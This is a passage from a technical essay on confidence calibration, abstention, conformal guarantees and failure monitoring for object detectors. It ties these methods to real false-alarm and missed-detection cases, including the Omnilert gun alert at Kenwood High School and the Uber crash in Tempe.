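| Calibration loss using NWD | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.111 |

The results support the criticism of IoU, since the loss based on it made the scores worse by all three tests. The case for NWD is weaker, because it reversed much of that decline but the detector trained with no calibration loss was still better by two of the three tests. Zhang and Su respond that the IoU test has the same fault they identify, but that doesn't explain the result for centres.

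Isotonic regression also reduced the gap for the detector trained with NWD, from 0.071 to 0.064 by the IoU test and from 0.086 to 0.082 by the NWD test. Zhang and Su compare post-hoc methods only on detectors trained with a calibration loss, so it is unclear whether that loss adds anything once the scores have been rescaled.

Their argument is about boxes that are slightly off a real person. If a detector reports a warm patch of pavement as a person and no one is nearby, that is a false positive by any of these definitions.

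### What rescaling can't do

Calibration is a property of groups of detections, and a group can be right on average even when its members differ greatly. On COCO, isotonic regression lowered LaECE0 from 12.7 to 7.7, but the average gap between score and IoU for individual detections fell only from 27.1 to 23.1. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because even a calibrated score of 0.6 for an ambiguous smudge is far from the outcome each time. The rest comes from giving easy and difficult detections the same score. For the same reason, Küppers and colleagues found that a correction based only on the score left large errors for boxes of particular sizes.

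Even when its detections are calibrated, a detector gives no probability that a region is empty, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out. Combining scores for single pixels doesn't supply one either. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 chance of being empty, multiplying those chances gives only 0.37 for the whole region, because the calculation treats neighbouring pixels as independent. For regions of one size, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002. But applying the same Platt correction to regions of other sizes left the error at about its original level.

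For false alarms, the main limitation is that these methods preserve the order of scores within a class, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates. If a shadow and a person both score 0.90, a method that uses only the score gives them the same new value. If half of the detections scored 0.90 are shadows, a calibrated detector will score them all at 0.50. The operator then knows how unreliable these detections are, but any threshold that removes the shadow also removes the person.

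Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold for YOLOv8 meant to miss at most 20 per cent of objects, but when fitted on clear days, it missed between 28 and 36 per cent at night. Fitting new thresholds for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, because too many real objects scored lower than background.

Only additional information can separate two detections with the same score. Taylor and colleagues propose estimating each detection's chance of being right from 68 features, including the size of the box, its overlap with stronger boxes and the scores for other classes. Another option is to combine several detectors. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) averages their scores and counts a detector that found nothing as 0. If three detectors all give the person 0.90 but only one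 reports the shadow, also at 0.90, the person stays at 0.90 and the shadow drops to 0.30. This works only if the detectors make different mistakes, and it isn't guaranteed to help. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests, combining six detectors gave a D-ECE of 9.1, slightly worse than the 8.6 of a single uncalibrated detector, partly because the method for grouping their boxes merged neighbouring objects.

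## Abstention: deciding when not to answer

A region with a 60 per cent chance of containing a person may be too uncertain to justify an alarm but too risky to ignore, and an ordinary detector has to do one or the other. Abstention adds a third option, such as showing the region to a guard. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how well the system separates doubtful cases from the rest.

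### Chow's rule

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed person costs 4 and a referral to a guard costs 0.3. If the chance that a region contains a person is p, the expected costs are

report: 1 − p

stay silent: 4p

refer: 0.3.

Reporting has a lower expected loss than referring if p is above 0.70, and staying silent has a lower expected loss than referring if p is below 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. The system should refer any detection with p between these thresholds. At p = 0.6, for example, the expected loss is 0.40 for reporting, 2.40 for staying silent and 0.30 for referring.

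This is a version of Chow's rule, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest case, in which both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c. The system then refers whenever p is between c and 1 − c.

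If nobody is available to take referrals, the best threshold in the example is 0.2, where the expected loss from reporting, 1 − p, equals the expected loss from silence, 4p. Taylor and colleagues let users set the threshold through λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. The system keeps a detection if its chance of being right is at least 1 / (1 + λ), so λ = 4 gives 0.2. At p = 0.2, reporting and silence both have an expected loss of 0.8, and at any other p one of them has a lower loss. A referral with a loss above 0.8 is therefore never worthwhile.

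Chow's rule requires the true chance that a region contains a person, which may differ from the displayed score. If a detector displays 0.9 for regions that contain a person 60 per cent of the time, they all pass the threshold of 0.70 and none is referred to a guard. A thousand of them produce 400 false alarms, for a total loss of 400 instead of the 300 from referring them all. Errors that don't move a score across a threshold do no harm. For example, the system would report a region with a true chance of 0.75 whether it displayed 0.75 or 0.95. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

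### Coverage and the error that remains

In selective prediction, a system may abstain, so evaluating it requires two measures. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers and risk as the average error on those cases.

Referring cases lowers risk only if the signal used to choose them picks out likely errors. A system that decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong has a risk of 10 per cent. If it refers 200 cases that include 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain among 800 decisions, so risk falls to 5 per cent and coverage is 80 per cent. If it refers 200 cases at random, about 80 errors remain, so risk is still about 10 per cent.

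Image classifiers have had usable signals for when to abstain for some time. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a network answered only when its softmax score passed a threshold. It answered for 60 per cent of the images, and its error on those fell to 2 per cent, counting an answer as wrong only if the right label was not among the network's top five.

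### Why silence is ambiguous

A classifier is expected to give one answer per image, so an abstention is easy to see. A detector's abstention is hard to see because it returns nothing both when it finds only background and when a region might contain a person but scores below the operating threshold. If the threshold is raised from 0.2 to 0.7, a half-hidden person scored at 0.6 produces the same output as a bare wall, even though the detector looks more cautious. With the costs above, returning nothing for that region costs 2.40, six times as much as an alarm.

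A second, lower threshold partly solves the problem by letting the system list regions that score between 0.075 and 0.70 separately as uncertain. But the system still can't flag a person whose best box scores 0.01. For that reason, some methods flag doubtful detections and others flag doubtful images.

### Signals for doubting a detection

The confidence score is itself a signal of doubt, and researchers have looked for others that might expose a confident error. Gaussian YOLOv3, from 2019, estimates a variance for each coordinate of the box. Detectors of this kind typically train with a loss such as

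loss = error² / (2 × variance) + ½ × log(variance).

A large variance reduces the penalty for a misplaced edge, but the loss's second term penalizes large variances everywhere. For edges that are usually about 10 pixels off, the loss is lowest at a variance of 100.

Box variance measures uncertainty about where an object's edges are. That is not the main doubt about a false positive, because a misidentified coat on a hook can have perfectly clear edges. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) compared how well different signals separate images of familiar objects from images without any. It used AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random unfamiliar image as more doubtful than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On two versions of Faster R-CNN, box variance reached 85 to 88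 per cent and the ordinary confidence score 94 per cent.

Dropout sampling, which researchers were applying to detectors by 2017, repeats a prediction many times with a random part of the network's features switched off each time. A "person" score that swings between 0.2 and 0.95 depends on a few features and is less reliable than one that stays near 0.9. An ensemble compares the predictions of separately trained networks in the same way, which requires running all of them. Both methods miss an error if every version makes it.

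Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, measured how much the network would have to change to fit its own answer perfectly. They treat a detection as if it were the correct label, compute the loss for the overlapping boxes of the same class, and take the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight. For a sigmoid score p, the part of the gradient that belongs to the final layer is

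(p − 1) × features.

Two detections that score 0.90 can have different gradients if their features differ. But the factor p − 1 shrinks toward zero as the score p rises, so this part of the signal is weakest for the most confident errors. The gradients of the box loss add information about how well the overlapping boxes agree.

A small model trained on labelled detections then converts summaries of the gradients into a probability that the detection is right. Riedlinger and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on 2,000 KITTI images containing 1,152 pedestrians. With thresholds set so that each method missed 50 pedestrians, the ordinary score gave about 1,200 false positives. Dropout sampling and gradients each gave 600 to 700. Combining both with statistics on the boxes that non-maximum suppression discards reduced the false positives to about 450.

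The advantage disappeared when misses and false positives counted equally, and the ordinary score then had the lowest total, at about 350 errors. The extra signals helped most at low thresholds, where the detector reports nearly every pedestrian but also a lot of background. The small model was also trained on KITTI images similar to the test images, and Riedlinger and colleagues call for tests under domain shift before anyone relies on it for safety.

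### Rejecting a whole image

Oksuz and colleagues required detectors to accept or reject each image before reporting any objects. Their test rewards a detector for rejecting images with no familiar objects and penalises it for rejecting ordinary or moderately damaged ones. It allows either choice on the most heavily damaged images, which may no longer contain enough evidence.

To decide, they take the three most confident detections and average 1 minus the score. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 give

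(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.25.

This simple average reached an AUROC of 94 to 95 per cent on everyday photographs and about 97 per cent on driving scenes. Averaging over all detections did worse, because a detector may return up to 100 boxes for a few objects, and most of those boxes are noise. The signal was weaker for unfamiliar photographs that resembled familiar ones, at 84 to 86 per cent for everyday scenes, compared with over 99 per cent for pictures of house numbers.

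The method would need changes before it could run on a security camera. A clear image of an empty yard might have top scores of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, which gives an uncertainty of 0.96, so the system would reject a routine image. A mop mistaken for a person with a score of 0.90 in an otherwise empty corridor would get the same result as a lone person with that score.

Oksuz and colleagues combined rejection, accuracy and calibration into one score, and the best detectors reached only 43.5 per cent on everyday photographs and 44.7 per cent on driving scenes. The detectors scored 86 to 91 per cent on rejection, but lost most of their marks on the images they accepted, which came from different datasets than the training images.

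Confidence scores are a poor guide to image quality, because a badly degraded image may produce no detections. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the damage directly. They attach a small network to the detector's features and train it on pairs of different photographs damaged in the same way, such as with the same blur and noise. Training pulls the outputs for each pair together and pushes the outputs for different kinds of damage apart, so the network learns to sort images by damage rather than content. The warning signal is the distance between the network's output for a new image and its average output for clean images.

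On COCO images with simulated damage, this distance separated clean from damaged images with an AUROC of 88.6 per cent at the mildest level and 97.1 at the most severe. The best signal based on the detector's own outputs scored 54.7 and 77.7. The distance was less reliable in real weather, with an AUROC of 64 to 91 per cent for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog in three driving datasets, or 72 to 97 when the training included simulated weather.

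A monitor like this can help interpret the result when a detector reports nothing. If the image is clean, the yard is probably empty, but if the image is badly degraded, someone should check. The monitor doesn't estimate whether the detections are right. A detector may cope well with a slightly blurred image, and a sharp picture of a mannequin would raise no warning even if the detector reported a person. A new camera may also need a new warning threshold.

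Another response to a poor image is to change the operating threshold. Becker and colleagues trained a monitor to predict recall and false positives at every threshold from a single unlabelled image. With a limit of 0.1 false positives per image, the monitor raised average recall to 0.462, from 0.438 with a cautious fixed threshold. It stayed within the limit in all 18 test conditions after an adjustment based on labelled images, but exceeded it in about ten without that adjustment.

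### Predicting missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tr ​ains a monitor to predict detection errors directly. The researchers ran YOLOv8 on COCO images of people and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. The monitor compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on unlabelled images. It is trained to make the two sets of features agree on safe images and disagree on unsafe ones, so it rejects an image when they disagree.

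With the monitor set to wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe images, recall among the accepted images was 84.5 per cent, up from 64.3 per cent with no monitor. Filters for unfamiliar objects raised recall only slightly, to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent, because most of the missed people were in ordinary photographs. On images of bad weather, the monitor raised recall from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report coverage, the share of images the monitor accepts, so it is hard to judge how useful the gain in recall is. The monitor raises recall by removing images from the count, not by finding people the detector missed. It probably removes many crowd scenes, since one missed face among thirty makes an image unsafe. If it accepts 80 per cent of images, a guard could check the rest, but if it accepts only 30 per cent, the guard would have to check the other 70 per cent.

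The monitor doesn't learn to catch false alarms, because an image counts as safe if the detector finds everyone, even if it also reports a coat as a person. The COCO test images all contain people, so the results give little evidence about empty scenes. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds considerable computation.

### Conformal prediction for detectors

The methods so far indicate doubt but give no guarantee about the errors that remain. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled images to set a threshold with a guarantee, and it assumes nothing about how the detector works. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control, a form of conformal prediction, to the whole output of a detector.

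An engineer chooses a limit α, such as 0.10, for the average share of people missed per image. The engineer then runs the detector on n labelled images that played no part in training, and calculates the average share missed, R, at each operating threshold. The system uses the highest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. With n = 199 and α = 0.10, the calculation might look like this:

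| Threshold | Average share missed | Value to compare with 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| 0.40 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The system would use a threshold of 0.35. At 0.40, the miss rate on the labelled images was below 10 per cent, but not far enough below to allow for a possible miss on the next image. With only eight labelled images, the 1 added to account for the next image would exceed the limit by itself.

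The guarantee is

E[share of people missed in a new image] ≤ α.

The E stands for an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new calibration images and a new test image, so the detector can still miss more than 10 per cent of people in a particular image or at a particular site.

A useless detector can also have a low average miss rate. If only one image in ten contains a person, and images without people count as having no misses, a detector that never reports anyone has an average miss rate of 0.10. A security camera needs a guarantee calculated only from images that contain people.

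Andéol and colleagues also add margins to the boxes and give each detection a set of possible labels, such as "boat or plane", which should usually include the right one. A set of two labels shows doubt more clearly than a single label with a score of 0.5. But the guarantee that the set will usually include the right label applies to real objects. A false positive also gets a set of labels, which might not include "nothing there".

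Like PLUM's guarantee, this one requires new images to come from the same conditions as the calibration images. Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions differ, using DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold meant to limit misses to 20 per cent, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19 per cent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

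### Which errors the guarantee covers

Taylor and colleagues' night-time thresholds produced up to 117 false positives per image without violating the guarantee, because it limits only misses. Lowering the threshold can never increase misses, so the procedure can always make the detector safer on this measure by reporting more detections.

One of the losses that Andéol and colleagues use checks only whether the detector returns at least as many boxes as there are objects. If an image contains one person and the detector misses that person but reports a coat, the loss is zero. A later step widens the boxes to cover real objects, so it could stretch the coat's box until it includes the person. In a test on COCO with a limit of 0.02, the system kept an average of 11.7 boxes per image, while COCO's validation images average 7.3 labelled objects.

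Other versions of conformal prediction do limit false positives. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that shrinks the outline of a predicted object until, with a chosen probability, the wrongly marked pixels that remain make up no more than a set fraction of the original area. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a test that limits the chance of flagging a normal case. For a camera, an engineer could collect 999 images of the empty scene, record the highest "person" score in each, and raise an alarm only when a new image scores higher than all of them. If the new image is also empty and comes from the same conditions, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 1,000.

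Even that limit may be too loose for a camera, because at one image per second it allows an average of 86 false alarms a day. The test also gives no guarantee about how many real people score too low to raise an alarm.

No threshold can limit both false positives and misses if the scores don't separate people from background well enough, but better training can reduce the trade-off. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) included a guaranteed limit on misses in the training objective of a network that marks tumours in medical images, and reduced the false positive rate by 23 to 42 per cent at the same limit. A detector might benefit in the same way, but the experiment didn't include one.

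A guarantee about the average error rate protects ambiguous cases least. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied software that watches surgical video and confirms when the surgeon has a safe view of the anatomy. With false confirmations limited to about 10 per cent, the rate was 10 per cent overall but 17 to 21 per cent for videos on which experts disagreed. When the guarantee was extended to the disputed videos, the share of safe views that one version confirmed in time fell from 33 to 11 per cent.

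Taylor and colleagues cite a similar result for a detector of lung nodules in CT scans. When misses were limited to 10 per cent, the detector produced 2.25 false positives per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked. It produced 118 per scan at the same limit for a set that included nodules with little agreement among readers. To catch nodules that experts can't agree on, a detector must also report many other things that look equally plausible.

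### Whether abstention only moves the problem

One objection to abstention is that referring hard cases to people leaves them with the work the system was supposed to do. If each of 50 cameras refers ten regions an hour and each region takes ten seconds to check, the referrals create 83 minutes of work every hour. Further referrals become less useful as a guard falls behind, so the fixed cost of 0.3 in Chow's rule is too low for a busy control room.

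In the darkest of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulated images, the detectors found nobody. Rejecting all of those images would therefore have lost no correct detections, despite the objection that a system that abstains in darkness will do so whenever people most need it. It would also have warned the operator that the system could no longer detect people, and the operator could then have switched on a lamp or sent a patrol. If neither is possible, the warning is still accurate but doesn't protect anyone.

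The choice is harder in moderate darkness. With a third of the light, Faster R-CNN still found some of the people, so rejecting all of those images would have discarded correct detections. A better design would keep the detections and refer only the images in which the detector found nothing.

Showing coverage alongside the error makes the choice clearer. Suppose a camera records 1,000 images on a dim evening, 100 of which show one person each, and the detector finds 40 of those people. The table compares three policies, ignoring false alarms and assuming the guard finds everyone in the referred images.

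| Policy | Coverage | Recall in decided images | People missed | Images referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every image | 100% | 40% | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| Refer the darker half | 50% | 70% | 15 | 500 | 210 |
| Decide only the 20 brightest | 2% | 100% | 0 | 980 | 294 |

The last policy has the highest recall, but it leaves nearly all the work to the guard. If each miss costs 4 and each referral costs 0.3, referring the darker half of the images has the lowest total cost. If each referral cost 0.4, that policy would cost 260, and letting the detector decide every image would cost less, even though it would miss 60 people.

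## From false detection to false alarm

A guard can check a few hundred doubtful images in an evening, but a school district's cameras may record hundreds of millions of frames a day. At that scale, even a detector that almost never makes a mistake can raise a false alarm every few minutes. The harm from each false alarm depends on the checks that follow and how quickly people have to act.

### How rare errors add up

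Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras and its software analyses one frame per second from each of them for ten hours a day. The number of frames is

7,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 252,000,000.

If one frame in a million produces a false alarm, staff will receive about 252 false alarms a day.

Suppose also that someone carries a visible gun past a camera once every 100 days and that the software always detects it. In that time, staff would receive about 25,200 false alarms and one real one. An alarm would have a 0.004 per cent chance of being real, although the software is right about 99.9999 per cent of frames. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. When guns are rare enough, false alarms outnumber real ones even if the detector is very accurate. An error rate of one frame in a billion would still mean about 25 false alarms for every real one.

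The calculation counts each frame separately, but staff respond to events, which can span many frames. A coat that triggers one camera for 252 seconds would account for all 252 of the day's false detections. If the software groups detections that are close together in place and time, the guard would get a single alarm for the coat.

Repeated frames also give a lookalike more chances to trigger an alarm. Suppose an umbrella has a 2 per cent chance of passing the operating threshold in any one frame, and the student carrying it is in view for 60 seconds. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be

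1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70.

The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames are so similar, but an error rate measured on single photographs can still greatly understate how often a video system will raise an alarm over the same object. Repeated frames also make the system more likely to detect a real gun. With a 30 per cent chance of detection per frame, 20 independent frames would make detection almost certain.

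### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School while waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. The school's cameras fed Omnilert Gun Detect, software that Baltimore County's schools introduced in 2023. The district reported over 7,000 connected cameras in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025), while the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500, according to The Banner.

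When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the same notifications for information only.

Omnilert issued the Kenwood alert at 7:04 pm, with images for human review. By 7:06 two district safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. By the time the first police officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, the alert had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

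The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, so a cancelled alert could still have reached the police through many people. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having all of them use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

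*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises what happened next, according to the students' lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. One officer then said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

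The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to Allen's hand, which held a packet that "extended slightly beyond the fingers" at a slight angle near the hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the packet's reflectivity contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the packet. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

### What the published figures measure

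The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required police notification. The students' lawsuit cites the same investigation for its claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives.

These percentages are easier to interpret with assumed totals. Suppose the software analysed 252 million frames a day for 360 school days and flagged 100,000 objects:

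| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Frames analysed | About 90 billion |
| Objects flagged by the software | 100,000 |
| Alerts forwarded to the district | 4,000 |
| Alerts requiring police notification | Fewer than 40 |

The alerts that didn't require the police were not necessarily false positives. Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that warranted closer inspection. An alert for a school officer's holstered pistol would be another example, because the detection would be correct but wouldn't require the police.

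Even if all 100,000 flags were wrong, the software would have wrongly flagged only about one frame in 900,000. A critic's claim that nearly every flag was false and the company's claim that the software was wrong about almost no frames could therefore both be accurate. Neither figure includes guns that the software missed or that the monitors dismissed by mistake.

The figures also don't show whether the alleged 90 per cent probability was calibrated. A calibrated detector is wrong on about one in ten detections it scores at 0.90, so a single error is little evidence of miscalibration. Checking the calibration would require the outcomes of all flags that scored about 0.90, including those the monitors discarded.

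The published percentages are consistent with both a well-calibrated score and one that is far too high. Suppose that the monitors discarded no flags scoring about 0.90 and that 40 forwarded alerts showed real guns. If 20 alerts scored about 0.90 and 18 of them showed guns, the score would be well calibrated. If 2,000 alerts had that score, at most 40 of them, or 2 per cent, could have shown guns, and the score would be far too high.

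Maryland is also conducting a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in public middle and high schools. However, the *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (Maryland Center for School Safety, 2025) explains that the published reports will omit information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it. The reports are therefore unlikely to show how accurate the software was in Baltimore County.

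The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it responds to moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Software that doesn't consider race can still make more errors for some groups than others, since clothing, lighting and the contrast between a hand and an object can differ between groups. Testing for that would require comparing false alerts across groups of students filmed under similar conditions, but it wouldn't show whether race affected the principal's decision.

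### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert and the district both said soon after the incident that the technology had worked as intended. An Omnilert spokesperson said its monitors verified the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", according to a news article reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. On this view, the software should be sensitive because people could die if it misses a gun, and people should correct the resulting false alerts. Government Technology reports that the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended the use of the software.

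Supporters can also point to successes. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had called for a review, said that the district and police had shown him cases where the system helped prevent bad outcomes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions another district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Such cases show that the technology can find guns, but not how many false alerts there were for each gun found or whether staff would have found the guns anyway.

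The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. In *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, blames a "chain of human failures". It argues that Omnilert's monitors should have recognised the mistake and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

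The complaint also accuses officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That goes too far, because the district had a review procedure and its safety staff followed it within two minutes. The criticism of how officials handled the cancellation is stronger, since the inspector general found weaknesses that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as active threats. The inspector general also couldn't verify that staff had received the in-person training the district described, because no one supplied attendance records.

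The defence therefore accounts for the first two minutes better than the next 17. If a system relies on people to correct its errors, each correction has to reach everyone who saw the original alert. On its page about the case, the Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Any of these steps might have changed what happened at Kenwood, whatever score the software gave.

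Police also responded to another false alert in Kenwood's district. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 report from Parkville High School, where an AI system flagged a possible gun, staff moved students, and police found no threat.

### A clarinet in Florida and a handgun in Nashville

An AI weapons detector at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into a Code Red lockdown. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* reports no physical injuries but describes disruption and concern among students and staff. This false alarm affected the whole school, whereas the one at Kenwood mostly affected four students. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary without a confidence score or an image, so it is weak evidence about why the detector made the mistake.

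A lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges the opposite error. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then killed himself. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit the system. No court has found these claims to be true.

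The remedy for a miss like this depends on its cause. If a camera recorded the handgun clearly and the software scored it just below the operating threshold, a lower threshold would have detected it but also produced more false alerts everywhere else. If the gun was hidden or only a few pixels wide, a lower threshold might have produced the extra false alerts without detecting it.

### Waiting for several frames

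A system can reduce false alarms without changing its detector by requiring several detections of the same object before it raises an alarm. The table compares two rules over five frames, assuming the frames are independent.

| Object | Chance of detection per frame | At least 1 of 5 frames | At least 3 of 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, partly hidden | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Lookalike that triggers the detector occasionally | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
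| Lookalike that triggers it nearly every time | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Requiring three detections removes most of the false alarms from the occasional lookalike but almost none from the persistent one. It also misses nearly a third of the partly hidden guns. A longer window would recover many of those guns but delay the alarm.

The weak assumption is that the frames are independent. A video camera might record five frames in a sixth of a second, during which a hand barely moves, so all five frames are likely to contain the same misleading shape. Frames one second apart give more new information, but collecting five of them takes four seconds.

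Olmos, Tabik and Herrera tested an early version of this rule for guns in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017). Their system, based on Faster R-CNN, raised an alarm after five successive correct detections. It did so in under 0.2 seconds in 27 of 30 video scenes containing handguns, so waiting for five frames need not cause a long delay when a gun is reasonably visible. But because the result comes from scenes with guns, it doesn't show how many false alarms the rule would prevent on a school's cameras.

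At Kenwood, a few more seconds of video might have shown Allen lifting a crisp to his mouth. A rule that only counted detections could still have raised a false alarm if his hand had stayed near his hip. More frames help most when the system checks them for evidence against a gun as well as for repeated signs of one.

### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor can supply evidence that more video frames cannot. Suppose a camera system and a second sensor each detect 90 per cent of guns. The camera system raises 250 false alarms a day, and the second sensor wrongly confirms 2 per cent of them. If the alarm requires both to detect a gun and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 5 a day, but detection falls to 81 per cent. Sounding the alarm when either detects a gun would raise detection to 99 per cent, but would add the second sensor's false alarms to the camera's.

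The errors of an object detector and a second sensor are often not independent. A metal detector could rule out a wooden stick that resembles a rifle, but a clarinet's metal keys might set it off too. The second sensor also has to cover the same place. Baltimore County's schools use Open Gate, a walk-through weapons screening system, but a gate at an entrance can't check an alert about students on the benches outside.

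Thermal cameras have long measurably improved the detection of people. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, recorded matching colour and thermal images of streets by day and night. Adding the thermal images to a detector of that period reduced its average miss rate by 15 per cent over a fixed range of false positives per image. An operator could instead raise the threshold until the miss rate returned to its old level, which would reduce false positives. A thermal camera would help less with guns, because a pistol and a crisp packet held in the hand may both be close to the temperature of their surroundings.

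### What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers can use knowledge that a detector lacks, such as what students usually do after football practice. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitors forwarded the alert, but the district's reviewers cancelled it within two minutes. The case supports having a second review and suggests that a single reviewer's decision on an ambiguous image is unreliable.

The 96 per cent filtering figure shows that the monitors greatly reduced the district's workload. The figure would be almost the same if they had discarded flags for several real guns, because real guns would make up so few of the flags.

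Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Security staff have more training and stronger reasons to be careful than the volunteers, but reviewers who see thousands of harmless objects for each gun face a similar problem. Every false alarm sent to them makes real guns a smaller share of what they see.

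Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a risk that the Lawyers' Committee wants staff training to address. A displayed probability of 90 per cent could make an unclear object look more like a gun. To limit this effect, reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the score.

Adding reviewers also has drawbacks. If two teams each dismiss 10 per cent of real guns and their mistakes are independent, together they dismiss 19 per cent. Each team also takes time. Two minutes was fast enough to cancel the Kenwood alert before anyone called the police, but it would be a long wait during a shooting.

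### When a car waits too long

A self-driving car has much less time than a school to check whether an alarm is false. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her soon afterwards. The software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, discarding evidence of where she was heading as she crossed the road.

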